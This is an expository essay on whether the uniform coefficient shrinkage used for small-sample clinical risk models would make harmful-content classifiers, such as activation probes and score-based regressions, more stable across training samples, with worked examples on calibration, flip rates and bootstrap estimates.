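# Can coefficient shrinkage stabilise harmful-content classifiers trained on few labels?

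## Two kinds of classifier and the argument that links them

A harmful-content classifier takes a piece of text, such as a forum post or a chatbot's reply, and returns a score for how likely the text is to break a rule about harm. A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a medical event. Many models of both kinds use logistic regression, and both kinds often have to be fitted to a small training sample, meaning few labelled examples.

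Uniform shrinkage is clinical statisticians' standard correction for one effect of small samples. After fitting a model, they multiply all its coefficients by the same factor, usually below 1. By analogy, this step might also make harmful-content classifiers more stable, so that two teams who labelled different batches of a few hundred posts would end up with much the same classifier.

### Logistic regression in one example

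Suppose a forum wants to find abusive comments. It describes each comment by two features: how many words from a list of insults it contains, and whether it addresses another user (1 if so, 0 if not). Logistic regression attaches a coefficient, or weight, to each feature and adds a constant, the intercept. The resulting sum is the linear predictor. With invented numbers:

linear predictor = −3 + 1.2 × (insults) + 0.9 × (addresses a user)

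This sum can be any number, so a second formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−linear predictor))

A linear predictor of 0 gives a probability of 50%. A comment with three insults aimed at another user has a linear predictor of −3 + 3.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, which gives 82%. The forum picks a threshold, say 50%, and flags every comment above it. *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form for clinical models, with patient characteristics (which clinicians call predictors) in place of insults.

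The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the labels in the training sample most probable. A small sample contains accidental patterns as well as real ones, and the method fits both. If moderators label forty comments and by chance none of the forum's many friendly insults is among them, the coefficient for insults will be too large. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that overfitting typically makes predictions on new data too extreme, which means too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk cases.

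The middle column of the table below shows the share of such comments that moderators would judge abusive. The right-hand column shows the predictions of an overfitted model with an intercept of −5 and coefficients of 2.0 and 1.5.

| Comment | True share abusive | Overfitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No insults, addresses nobody | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| One insult, addresses a user | 29% | 18% |
| Three insults, addresses a user | 82% | 92% |

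The calibration slope measures this exaggeration. To get it, a statistician fits a second logistic regression to new labelled cases, with the true outcome as the target and the old model's linear predictor as the only feature. The slope is the coefficient on that feature. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread about as widely as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. For the overfitted forum model the slope is 0.6, since multiplying each of its linear predictors by 0.6 gives the correct one (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for the comment with three insults). This example is simplified, because both coefficients are too large by the same ratio. With a real small sample, the error differs from one coefficient to another, and some coefficients may be too small or have the wrong sign.

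Another measure, the AUROC, depends only on how a model ranks examples. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinical papers often call it the C-statistic. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had checked on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

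Overfitting can hurt both measures at once. A stroke study from July 2026, *Clinical correlates, procedural benchmarks, and reperfusion–outcome dissociation after mechanical thrombectomy*, reports a model with an AUROC of 0.703 and a calibration slope of 1.00 on its own training sample. (A model fitted by maximum likelihood always has a slope of 1 on its training sample.) The researchers then corrected for overfitting with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the dataset with replacement many times. The corrected AUROC was 0.600 and the corrected slope was 0.47. They say nobody should use the model on patients.

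### The typical clinical risk model

*Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. The median study considered 19 candidate predictors, kept 6, and had a training sample of 573 people, of whom about 100 had the event being predicted. Most clinical models therefore have between 5 and 30 candidate predictors, such as age, blood pressure or a test result, each of which a researcher picked for a reason.

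*Identification of clinical predictors for functional recovery in patients with thoracolumbar fractures* presents a model of recovery from spinal injury that is fairly typical in structure, though larger than most. The model uses 8 predictors chosen from 23 candidates, and its data cover 1,032 patients, 206 of whom recovered function within a year. The outcome is something that happened to a patient and that a clinic recorded.

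Doctors and patients then use the probability directly. QRISK estimates guide decisions about lifestyle and preventive treatment, and a couple deciding on in vitro fertilisation will want to know whether their chance of a live birth is 15% or 40%. A model that ranks couples perfectly still misleads them if every estimate is twice the true chance. This is why the calibration slope gets so much attention in medicine.

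The samples are often too small. In *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) could calculate a recommended minimum for 94 models, and 73% of those fell short of it. A correction that needs no new patients is therefore appealing. Uniform shrinkage is one such correction, and modellers often use it, according to Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*. For example, *Novel risk models based on screening history results* (November 2026) applies it to lung cancer models, multiplying each model's coefficients by its bootstrap-corrected calibration slope and then re-estimating the intercept.

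### Three kinds of harmful-content classifier

The classifier closest in build to a clinical model is **a regression on a few features or scores**, like the forum's. The features can be word counts, but *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) mentions two better sources: Detoxify, a family of toxicity models that return a score for each of several categories, and methods that break a policy into yes-or-no checks. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that a newer tool, PolicyLM, returns scores from 0 to 1 for several categories of a platform's own policy in one pass. A platform could take half a dozen such scores, label a few hundred posts, and fit a logistic regression that weights the scores to match its moderators' judgement. The scores and labels are easy to obtain,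 but published examples of fitting such a regression seem to be rare. This gap matters because clinical experience would carry over most directly to this design.

**An activation probe** is also usually a logistic regression, but its features are activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every word or word fragment it processes. The simplest probe takes one layer's activations for the last fragment of the text and gives each a coefficient. No human picked these features, and any one of them may have no meaning on its own. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Their probe of this kind, on a model with 7 billion parameters, has 3,584 coefficients.

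In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) fitted probes for self-harm posts on datasets of only 400 and 600 labelled posts, with between 1,024 and 3,072 activations per post depending on the language model. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 on the smaller dataset and from 0.92 to 0.97 on the larger. They attribute the gap mainly to the posts themselves, since the smaller dataset has more figurative language. Their probes and Wu and Wei's both use penalised regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients during fitting and so shrinks different coefficients by different amounts.

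A regression on text embeddings belongs with the probes. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a whole text, and the regression also uses those numbers as its features.

**A fine-tuned language model** is a classifier made by training the language model itself. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which replaces the final layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a linear classifier and trains the whole model on labelled examples. The last step still resembles a logistic regression, but its features change during training because the layers that produce them are trained too, and the model has billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Some safety models of this sort keep the original final layer and give their verdict as text.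 *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, describes a safety model built on a general one with 4 billion parameters.

McKenzie and colleagues compared how well probes, fine-tuned models and prompted models spot conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. Their probes did about as well as medium-sized language models by AUROC, with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the activations already exist once the monitored model has run. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of the serious ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

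### Why human labels run short

Large platforms have plenty of old moderation decisions but can be short of labels for the rule now in force. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a set of safety models in October, says that the company's traditional classifiers depend on thousands of hand-curated examples, that collecting these takes time and money, and that a change of policy means retraining. When a type of harm is new, there may be few examples to collect.

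Labels can go out of date quickly. In *Case as Judge* (2026), one policy change alters the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the test set. Probes add to the demand for labels because every new language model needs its own probe. Old texts can be run through the new model, but Wu and Wei note that retraining in practice requires new labels.

Having few labels is a bigger problem when violations are rare, because the number of examples in the rarer class mostly limits what a regression can learn. If 1% of posts break a rule, a team that labels 1,000 random posts will find about ten violations. The median clinical study in Ma and colleagues' review had ten times as many events.

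Researchers have ways around this. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, label their data and checked subsets by hand, and Wu and Wei built pairs of texts so that the label was known in advance. But someone still has to decide what counts as harmful under a particular policy, and when human raters make that decision, the training sample is likely to be small.

### What platforms do in 2026

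Many current systems avoid the problem by giving a large language model the written policy and the post and asking for a verdict. They estimate no coefficients from labels, so there are none to shrink. When the policy changes, the platform edits the policy text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the platform applies a threshold to the resulting probability. Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit has tried a tool of this general type in more than 700 communities. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is moving most of its content and advertising review to language models by the end of the year.

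Companies still use trained classifiers, mainly where speed and cost matter. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm, then sends the content they flag to a slower reasoning model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that works from the policy alone. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for chat messages at DoorDash, the delivery company, in which cheap models filter out the obvious cases and a language model scores the rest. So the question about shrinkage applies to part of moderation, mainly probes and first-stage filters, and to any regression that a platform fits on top of a language model's scores.

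### The argument in five premises

A clinical risk model and a probe both turn a weighted sum into a probability, and both can overfit a small training sample. In medicine, overfitting can be corrected with coefficient shrinkage, which takes little computation, so the argument concludes that content moderation should use it too. That inference needs five premises.

1. **Shrinkage stabilises clinical models.** If researchers refit a clinical model on another sample of patients from the same population, the shrunken versions differ from each other less than the unshrunken ones do.

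2. **The stability it gives is the kind moderation needs.** A model's coefficients, its probabilities, its ranking of cases and its final decisions can each vary from sample to sample. Whatever shrinkage steadies in a clinical model must be something that a platform also needs to keep steady.

3. **The method can be computed for these classifiers.** There has to be an ordinary fit whose coefficients one can multiply, and the training sample has to allow a usable estimate of the factor.

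4. **The labels measure the intended target.** A clinical model's outcome is a recorded event, such as a death or a recovery. A moderation label is a rater's verdict, and the argument takes that verdict to be the judgement the classifier should reproduce.

5. **Future data resemble the training data.** Pate and colleagues define the best shrinkage factor as the one that brings the calibration slope to 1 in the target population. An estimate from the training sample can aim at that value only if the posts to come are like the posts already labelled, in content, in the share that is harmful and in what counts as harmful.

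The argument's conclusion is that uniform shrinkage will make a harmful-content classifier trained on few human labels more stable from one training sample to the next, in a way that matters for its use.

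## What it means for a classifier to be stable across training samples

The claim that shrinkage makes models differ less from sample to sample is vague unless we specify which differences we mean, because two models can be nearly the same in one respect and very different in another.

Suppose two teams of moderators each label a few hundred of the forum's comments, drawn at random from the same month, and each team fits the two-feature logistic regression. With invented numbers, they get these linear predictors:

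Team A: −3 + 1.2 × (insults) + 0.9 × (addresses a user)

Team B: −3.2 + 0.9 × (insults) + 1.6 × (addresses a user)

| Comment | Team A's model | Team B's model |
|---|---|---|
| No insults, addresses nobody | 5% | 4% |
| One insult, addresses a user | 29% | 33% |
| Two insults, addresses nobody | 35% | 20% |
| Three insults, addresses a user | 82% | 75% |

Suppose only the last comment is abusive. Both models give it the highest score, so both have an AUROC of 1. At a threshold of 30%, each model flags that comment and wrongly flags one other. Team A's model flags the comment with two insults, and Team B's flags the comment with one insult. The models perform equally well, but the choice between them determines which of two innocent people has a comment removed.

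### Five things that can change

Stability here means how little a classifier changes when refitted on another sample of the same size from the same population. At least five things can change: the coefficients, the predicted probabilities, the ranking, the decisions and the measured performance.

A common measure for coefficients is cosine similarity, which treats each model's coefficients (without the intercept) as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two teams it is 0.92. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a model and a copy with every coefficient shrunk by the same proportion have a similarity of exactly 1. If the size of the coefficients matters, the standard deviation of each one across refits is also needed.

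Coefficients matter most when people read them. *Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model* presents a score card for women with acute pelvic pain, made by rounding a regression's coefficients to whole points. The researchers resampled their patients 800 times and got 798 different score cards, with only one resample reproducing the original.

For probabilities, the simplest measure is the average absolute difference between two models' predictions for the same case. Over the four comments, this is about 7 percentage points. With many refits, one can also measure the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of the predictions for a single case, as Miller and Blume (2026) do in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*.

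A rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. For the two teams it is 0.8, because the middle two comments swap places. On a real platform most posts are plainly harmless, so a correlation over all posts would mostly describe an ordering that nobody uses. If moderators can review 200 posts a day, the share of the top 200 that two models have in common is more useful. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes a related measure, top-k ambiguity, which records whether any of a set of equally good models would place a given person among the top k.

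Miller and Blume measure the stability of decisions with a flip rate, the proportion of pairs of refitted models that disagree about a case. If a share q of the refitted models flag a post, its flip rate is close to 2q(1 − q), which is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A flip rate of 0.30 means that about 82% of the models reach one decision and 18% reach the other.

Flip rates are hard to interpret if one model is stricter than another, so it helps to compare models at a matched flag rate, with each threshold set so that every model flags the same share of posts. It also matters whether disagreement is measured as a share of all posts or of flagged posts. Suppose two models each flag 200 of 10,000 posts, and 150 of those posts are flagged by both. The models disagree on only 1% of all posts, but a quarter of the posts each one flags are not flagged by the other.

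Measured performance is the easiest to report, as the standard deviation of AUROC or accuracy over refits tested on the same large set of cases, but it is a poor guide to the other four. Miller and Blume show this with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They drew 100 training samples of 500 patients, fitted a logistic regression with five predictors to each, and tested every model on the same 10,000 cases. Accuracy averaged 73.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the 95% range of predictions averaged 26 points wide, and the flip rate was 0.30 at a threshold of about 53%. With samples of 5,000, these fell to 8 points and 0.10. Flips were concentrated near the threshold. Even with samples of 500, the flip rate was 0.03 for true risks between 30% and 40%, and practically zero below that.

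The kind of stability a platform needs depends on how it uses the score. In a first-stage filter, the score mainly determines which posts reach the slower model, so stable decisions at a matched flag rate matter most. For a review queue, a stable top of the ranking matters most. Stable probabilities matter if someone uses the number itself, for instance to weigh the harm of a wrong removal against the harm of a missed threat. Few platforms have much reason to want stable coefficients for their own sake, unless an auditor or regulator will read them.

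### Riley and Collins's four levels

Clinical statisticians have mostly worked on the stability of probabilities. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) divide this stability into four levels, from the whole population down to one person. They illustrate the levels with a simulation in which the average risk is 50% and only one of eleven candidate predictors has a real effect. They drew 1,000 training samples of 100 people and fitted a model to each using the lasso, a form of penalised regression that can set coefficients to zero.

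1. The mean predicted risk. For 95% of the models it lay between about 42% and 58%.
2. The distribution of predicted risks, meaning how widely and in what shape a model spreads people between 0% and 100%. This differed noticeably between models, and so did their calibration.
3. The mean predicted risk in a subgroup. For people with low values of the one useful predictor, it mostly fell between 10% and 30%.
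4. The predicted risk of an individual. One person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85%.

This example needs at least 385 people, according to an earlier formula by Riley and colleagues. At that size the first two levels were fairly steady, but individual predictions still varied a great deal. For a forum, the third level might be comments in one dialect or about one religion. A classifier could be steady on average while its treatment of such a group depended heavily on which comments the moderators labelled.

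In a simulation the researcher can draw as many samples as they like. A real team has one, and Riley and Collins recommend the bootstrap as a substitute:

1. Fit the model to the training sample of n cases and record its prediction for each case.
2. Draw n cases from that sample at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on the resampled cases, repeating everything that went into the first one, including the selection of predictors and the tuning of any penalty.
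4. Use the new model to predict every case in the original training sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Compare their predictions with those of the original model.

The comparison gives several measures. For case i, with original prediction p_i and B new predictions p_1i to p_Bi, the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) is

MAPE for case i = (|p_1i − p_i| + … + |p_Bi − p_i|) / B

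and the average over all cases summarises the model. The classification instability index is the share of the new models that put a case on the other side of the threshold from the original model. The spread of the new models' AUROCs on the original sample covers performance.

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to a trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors had an average MAPE of 0.3 percentage points when fitted to all 40,830 patients, and 3.2 points when fitted to 300 patients, 21 of whom died. In the smaller sample, the bootstrap models' estimates ranged from 10% to 80% for a patient whom the original model put at 50%. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* had only 49 patients. Its model had an average MAPE of 17.6 points and an average classification instability index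 of 26%. For six of the patients, most of the bootstrap models disagreed with the published one.

For a moderation team using this procedure, a low MAPE means that the refits agree with the original model, but they could all be wrong together. The bootstrap also reuses the posts already labelled, and Riley and Collins warn that its results apply only to the population those posts came from. Posts from one thread or author tend to resemble each other, so it is probably better to resample whole threads or authors than single posts. The pelvic pain researchers did the equivalent by resampling whole patients.

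Two hundred refits take little time for a logistic regression but could require a lot of computation for a fine-tuned language model. Fewer refits may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that, on an employment dataset, a small set of models was enough to estimate how often equally good models conflict, provided that the set was diverse in both training data and model parameters.

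### A useless classifier that is perfectly stable

Imagine a classifier that ignores the text. The forum knows that about 10% of its comments are abusive, so the classifier returns 10% for every comment. Refitting changes nothing: the coefficients are always zero, the probabilities never move, and at a threshold of 50% no decision ever flips. Its AUROC is 0.5 every time. (If each team estimated the 10% from its own sample, the number would wobble slightly. With 400 labels the standard error is 1.5 points.)

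So stability cannot be the goal by itself. Anything that pulls predictions towards the base rate, as shrinkage does, will tend to reduce MAPE whether or not it makes the classifier more useful. It can also reduce the flip rate at a fixed threshold just because fewer comments score near the threshold. A fair comparison has to report how much harm each classifier catches as well as how stable it is, with every classifier flagging the same share of comments. The constant classifier fails this test because it gives every comment the same score, so it can only flag exactly 2% of comments by picking them at random.

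### Different coefficients, nearly the same ranking

Conversely, two models can have very different coefficients but behave alike. Suppose a platform scores each post with two toxicity tools, the scores are rescaled to have the same spread, and their correlation is 0.95. One training sample leads to coefficients of 2 and 0 on the two scores, and another leads to 0 and 2. The cosine similarity between the two coefficient vectors is 0. But each model's linear predictor is twice one of the scores, so the correlation between the models' outputs is 0.95 and they will rank most posts in a similar order.

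When two features nearly duplicate each other, the labels in a small sample contain little information about which one should get the weight, so the split depends largely on which examples happened to be sampled. This does little harm as long as the two features stay correlated.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a measure that takes account of such correlations. If u and v are the coefficient vectors of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, meaning the table of how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together, then

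weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

The ordinary cosine is the same formula without Σ. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' linear predictors on the data that Σ describes, so it measures how similarly two models score texts. For the two tools above, the weighted version gives 0.95 and the ordinary cosine gives 0.

The difference between the measures is large for activation probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports activations with 8,192 dimensions that effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions. In the remaining directions, two probes can have quite different coefficients with almost no effect on their scores. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They then compared each probe with a reference probe trained on the second dataset, to see how well each kind of cosine predicted the AUROC.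 Across several language models, layers and subjects, the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. Their datasets covered truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and their probes differed in task as well as in sample, so the result does not directly measure stability. But it is good evidence that the ordinary cosine can be a poor predictor of how a probe will behave.

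### Ten toxicity probes

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the situation of the two teams. Wehner and Fritz gave toxic comments from a public news-comment dataset to a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, recorded its activations while it wrote replies, and trained probes to detect toxic replies. They built ten probes in the same way, as penalised logistic regressions on one layer, but trained each on a separate set of 500 examples. The cosine similarity between pairs of probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, with a mean of 0.25.

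The probes' mean cosine of 0.25 is low, but it suggests they have something in common, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. As a rough approximation, each probe can be treated as a shared direction plus noise from its own sample. The shared direction then accounts for about a quarter of a probe's squared length, and the noise for the rest.

The probes still worked well. Wehner and Fritz's tables give AUROCs measured after they fine-tuned the language model in various ways. After ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROCs were 0.974 for one group of probes and 0.957 for two held-out probes. After other kinds of fine-tuning, held-out probes scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call the results noisy.

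Wehner and Fritz suggest that many weakly related directions can classify about equally well, but probes with high AUROCs can still disagree on individual texts. If toxic and harmless texts are equally common and a probe's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each class, an AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% at the best threshold. Two such probes would disagree on about 20% of texts if their mistakes were unrelated, and on none if they made the same mistakes. Wehner and Fritz do not report the weighted cosine or a flip rate, either of which would show where the ten probes fall in this range.

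The labels are a further limitation because they came from a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. Wehner and Fritz counted every reply it scored at 0.5 or above as toxic, so their probes learned to predict the output of a model that applies the same standard to every text. Human moderators are less consistent, and with 500 human labels the coefficients would probably vary more.

### A different seed is not a different sample

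Machine learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models perform about equally well on average but give conflicting predictions for the same case. The set of about equally good models is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give incompatible accounts of one death.

An early application to moderation was *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, 40 times on the same training data. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose error was close to that of a public reference model. They did the same with a second classifier and kept 16 of 20 versions.

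Gomez and colleagues define arbitrariness as the share of texts on which at least two of the kept models disagree. It was 34.2% for the first classifier and 23.9% for the second. They also measure pairwise disagreement, the share of texts on which two models picked at random disagree, which was 8.3% for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. Arbitrariness cannot fall as models are added, because a text counts even if only one model differs from the rest. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may therefore come from comparing 35 models with 16. Gomez and colleagues calculate that the first classifier's models split about 86% to 14% on a typical disputed text.

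The test texts were also hard to classify. Researchers had designed several of the datasets to defeat toxicity classifiers, and the best public model that Gomez and colleagues tried correctly classified only 58% of the texts in one of them. Ordinary posts would presumably produce less disagreement. Still, models disagreed on some texts that every human annotator had labelled the same way. Arbitrariness also varied with the target of the text. For the first classifier, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and around 30% for misogynist or misandrist speech.

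Not everyone accepts the word "arbitrary" for this. *Allocation Multiplicity* follows the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition, no model in a Rashomon set is arbitrary. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, adds that disagreement between models is sometimes useful. If every platform used the same classifier, a person it misclassified would be excluded from all of them, and some deliberate randomness could prevent that.

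For the question of small training samples, the more serious problem is that Gomez and colleagues never changed the sample. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats variation in the training data as a separate source of arbitrary decisions, and it can be much the larger one. Miller and Blume measured both in their simulated patients, again looking at those with a true risk between 40% and 50%:

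| Model, trained on 500 patients | What changed | Width of 95% range | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Training sample | 26 points | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression | Random seed only | 0 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network | Training sample | 49 points | 0.40 |
| Two-layer neural network | Random seed only | 14 points | 0.06 |

Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on neural networks as comparable to that of resampling the data. Their figures for 500 patients do not really support this, since the range from the seed alone is less than a third as wide as the range from resampling. The description fits better with 5,000 patients, where the seed gives a range of 9 points and resampling gives 15.

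Logistic regression scored zero on Gomez and colleagues' measure of arbitrariness because, with a penalty of the kind Miller and Blume used, each training sample has exactly one best set of coefficients, and a standard solver finds it whatever the seed. An activation probe fitted this way would also score zero, but it could still change a great deal if a different team did the labelling. Rerunning the training script with new seeds therefore doesn't measure the instability that shrinkage is meant to reduce.

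### Redrawing samples of harmful content

Few recent studies of harmful content redraw the labelled sample, and those that do tend to report only performance. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) adapts a classifier of abusive speech using labelled samples that range from 1-shot to 50-shot. For each size, the researchers redrew the examples five times and measured macro-F1, which averages a score for missed cases and false alarms over the classes. The standard deviation across draws, averaged over languages, was between 0.8 and 1.2 points, and the researchers were surprised that it did not shrink as the number of examples grew. Five draws give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but on this measure the classifier looks quite stable.

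A classifier's accuracy can be stable even when its decisions are not. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model five times on up to 5,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Accuracy was 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but only 88.5% of the test tweets received the same label in all five runs. Lu and Smith do not say that they redrew the training tweets between runs. If they changed only the random seed, new training samples would probably have changed more of the labels.

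A more direct experiment would be easy to run. The news-comment dataset that Wehner and Fritz used holds about 2 million comments, so a researcher could draw 100 separate samples of 500 without bootstrapping, fit a probe to each using human labels, and test all the probes on the same held-out comments. The researcher could then report the share of flagged comments that any two probes have in common, at a flag rate of 1% or 2%, to show how much two teams' classifiers differ. Repeating the comparison after shrinking each probe would test the argument.

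## What uniform shrinkage does and what it leaves unchanged

The researcher can work out part of that experiment's result with algebra before anyone labels a comment. If each of the 100 probes is shrunk by its own factor, any two of them will still flag the same number of comments in common at a flag rate of 1%. The probabilities will change, and so will any decision that depends on a fixed probability threshold.

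### The formula and the best factor

For a logistic regression with p features, x1 to xp, uniform shrinkage turns the linear predictor b0 + b1x1 + … + bpxp into

shrunken linear predictor = b0* + S × (b1x1 + … + bpxp)

with the same factor S for every feature. The intercept has to change too. Insult counts are never negative and usually have positive coefficients, so shrinking those coefficients lowers the score of every comment that contains an insult, and the average prediction drops below the true share of abusive comments. To prevent this, the modeller keeps the shrunken coefficients fixed and moves the intercept until the average predicted probability in the training sample equals the share of harmful examples there. As Pavlou and colleagues describe it, the result is to pull each prediction towards that overall share.

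The best S is the one that gives the shrunken model a calibration slope of 1 in the population. Shrinking by S divides the slope by S, because the regression that measures the slope offsets the smaller linear predictor with a proportionally larger coefficient. The forum's overfitted model had a slope of 0.6, so its best factor is 0.6. A factor of 0.8 would leave the slope at 0.75, and a factor of 0.5 would raise it to 1.2, which means predictions too close to the average. Pate and colleagues add that the best factor also minimises the expected squared error of the model's predictions.

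Each training sample produces a model with its own best shrinkage factor. Finding that factor exactly would require labels for the whole population, so a team with a few hundred labels has to estimate it.

### The formula of Copas, van Houwelingen and le Cessie

The idea goes back to *Regression, prediction and shrinkage*, a 1983 paper by the statistician John Copas. *Akaike Memorial Lecture 2020* (Copas, 2022) describes two applications that led to it. One was a regression that predicted the US Navy's costs for developing new aircraft. Copas fitted it to 8 aircraft and tested it on 23 others, where its predictions were far too spread out. The other was a logistic regression with six features, fitted to 91 convicted offenders referred by the courts to a psychiatric hospital in London. It predicted whether they would avoid another conviction for three years after leaving. The model gave the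 group with the best prospects an 88% chance, but in a second sample of patients only 68% of that group avoided another conviction.

Copas showed how to estimate this deterioration from the first sample alone. In a linear regression, the fitted predictions vary partly because cases really differ and partly because the estimated coefficients contain noise. On average,

variance of fitted predictions = variance of true predictions + pσ²/n

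where n is the sample size and σ² is the variance of the outcomes around their true predictions. Copas's factor is the estimated share of the variance that is real. It falls as a modeller adds useless features and rises towards 1 as the sample grows.

For logistic regression the corresponding approximation is

S = 1 − p/LR

LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the labels with the features than with an intercept alone. It equals twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A feature unrelated to the labels still raises LR by about 1 on average, because the model fits chance patterns in the sample. With p features, roughly p of the LR is therefore noise, and S is the share that remains. For the hospital model the formula gave 0.51, and predictions shrunk by that factor fitted the second sample well.

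Clinical researchers usually call this the heuristic shrinkage factor and credit it to van Houwelingen and le Cessie's *Predictive value of statistical models* (1990). They also proposed a cross-validated version, in which a modeller predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others, then measures the slope of the outcomes on those predictions. In *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage*, Vach (2001) examined why this version tends to produce factors smaller than 1.

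The heuristic formula is quick to apply but easy to misuse. According to Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, p should count every candidate feature, including those the modeller tried and dropped. If a team tests 40 toxicity scores, keeps 10 and gets an LR of 60, the formula gives 1 − 40/60 = 0.33. Counting only the 10 it kept would wrongly give 0.83. Pavlou and colleagues note that the formula should hold when the model discriminates only modestly and the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Toxicity scores probably don't meet the second condition, since on most platforms they cluster near zero.

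### The bootstrap estimate

The bootstrap estimate replaces the formula with a simulation of overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues set it out in steps that a moderation team could follow like this:

1. Draw a resample of the labelled comments, with replacement and of the same size as the training sample.
2. Fit a new model to the resample, repeating any feature selection.
3. Use the new model to calculate a linear predictor for every comment in the original training sample.
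4. Regress the original labels on that linear predictor and record the slope.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 200 times. The average slope is S.
6. Multiply the coefficients of the original model by S.
7. Refit the intercept with those coefficients held fixed.

The resample stands in for the training sample, and the training sample for the population. The slope in step 2 measures how much each new model overfits its resample. In simulations by Pate and colleagues, the bootstrap estimate was, on average, closer to the best shrinkage factor than the other estimate was.

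### Ten features and 200 comments

Suppose the forum's moderators label 200 comments that users have reported, and find 60 of them abusive. They fit a logistic regression with 10 features, all chosen beforehand, and LR is 60. The heuristic factor is

S = 1 − 10/60 = 0.83

To refit the intercept, one needs to know how the linear predictors are spread. If they follow a bell curve, a model with these numbers has linear predictors with a mean of about −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Keeping the average prediction at 30% then takes a further reduction of 0.11:

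shrunken linear predictor = 0.83 × original linear predictor − 0.11

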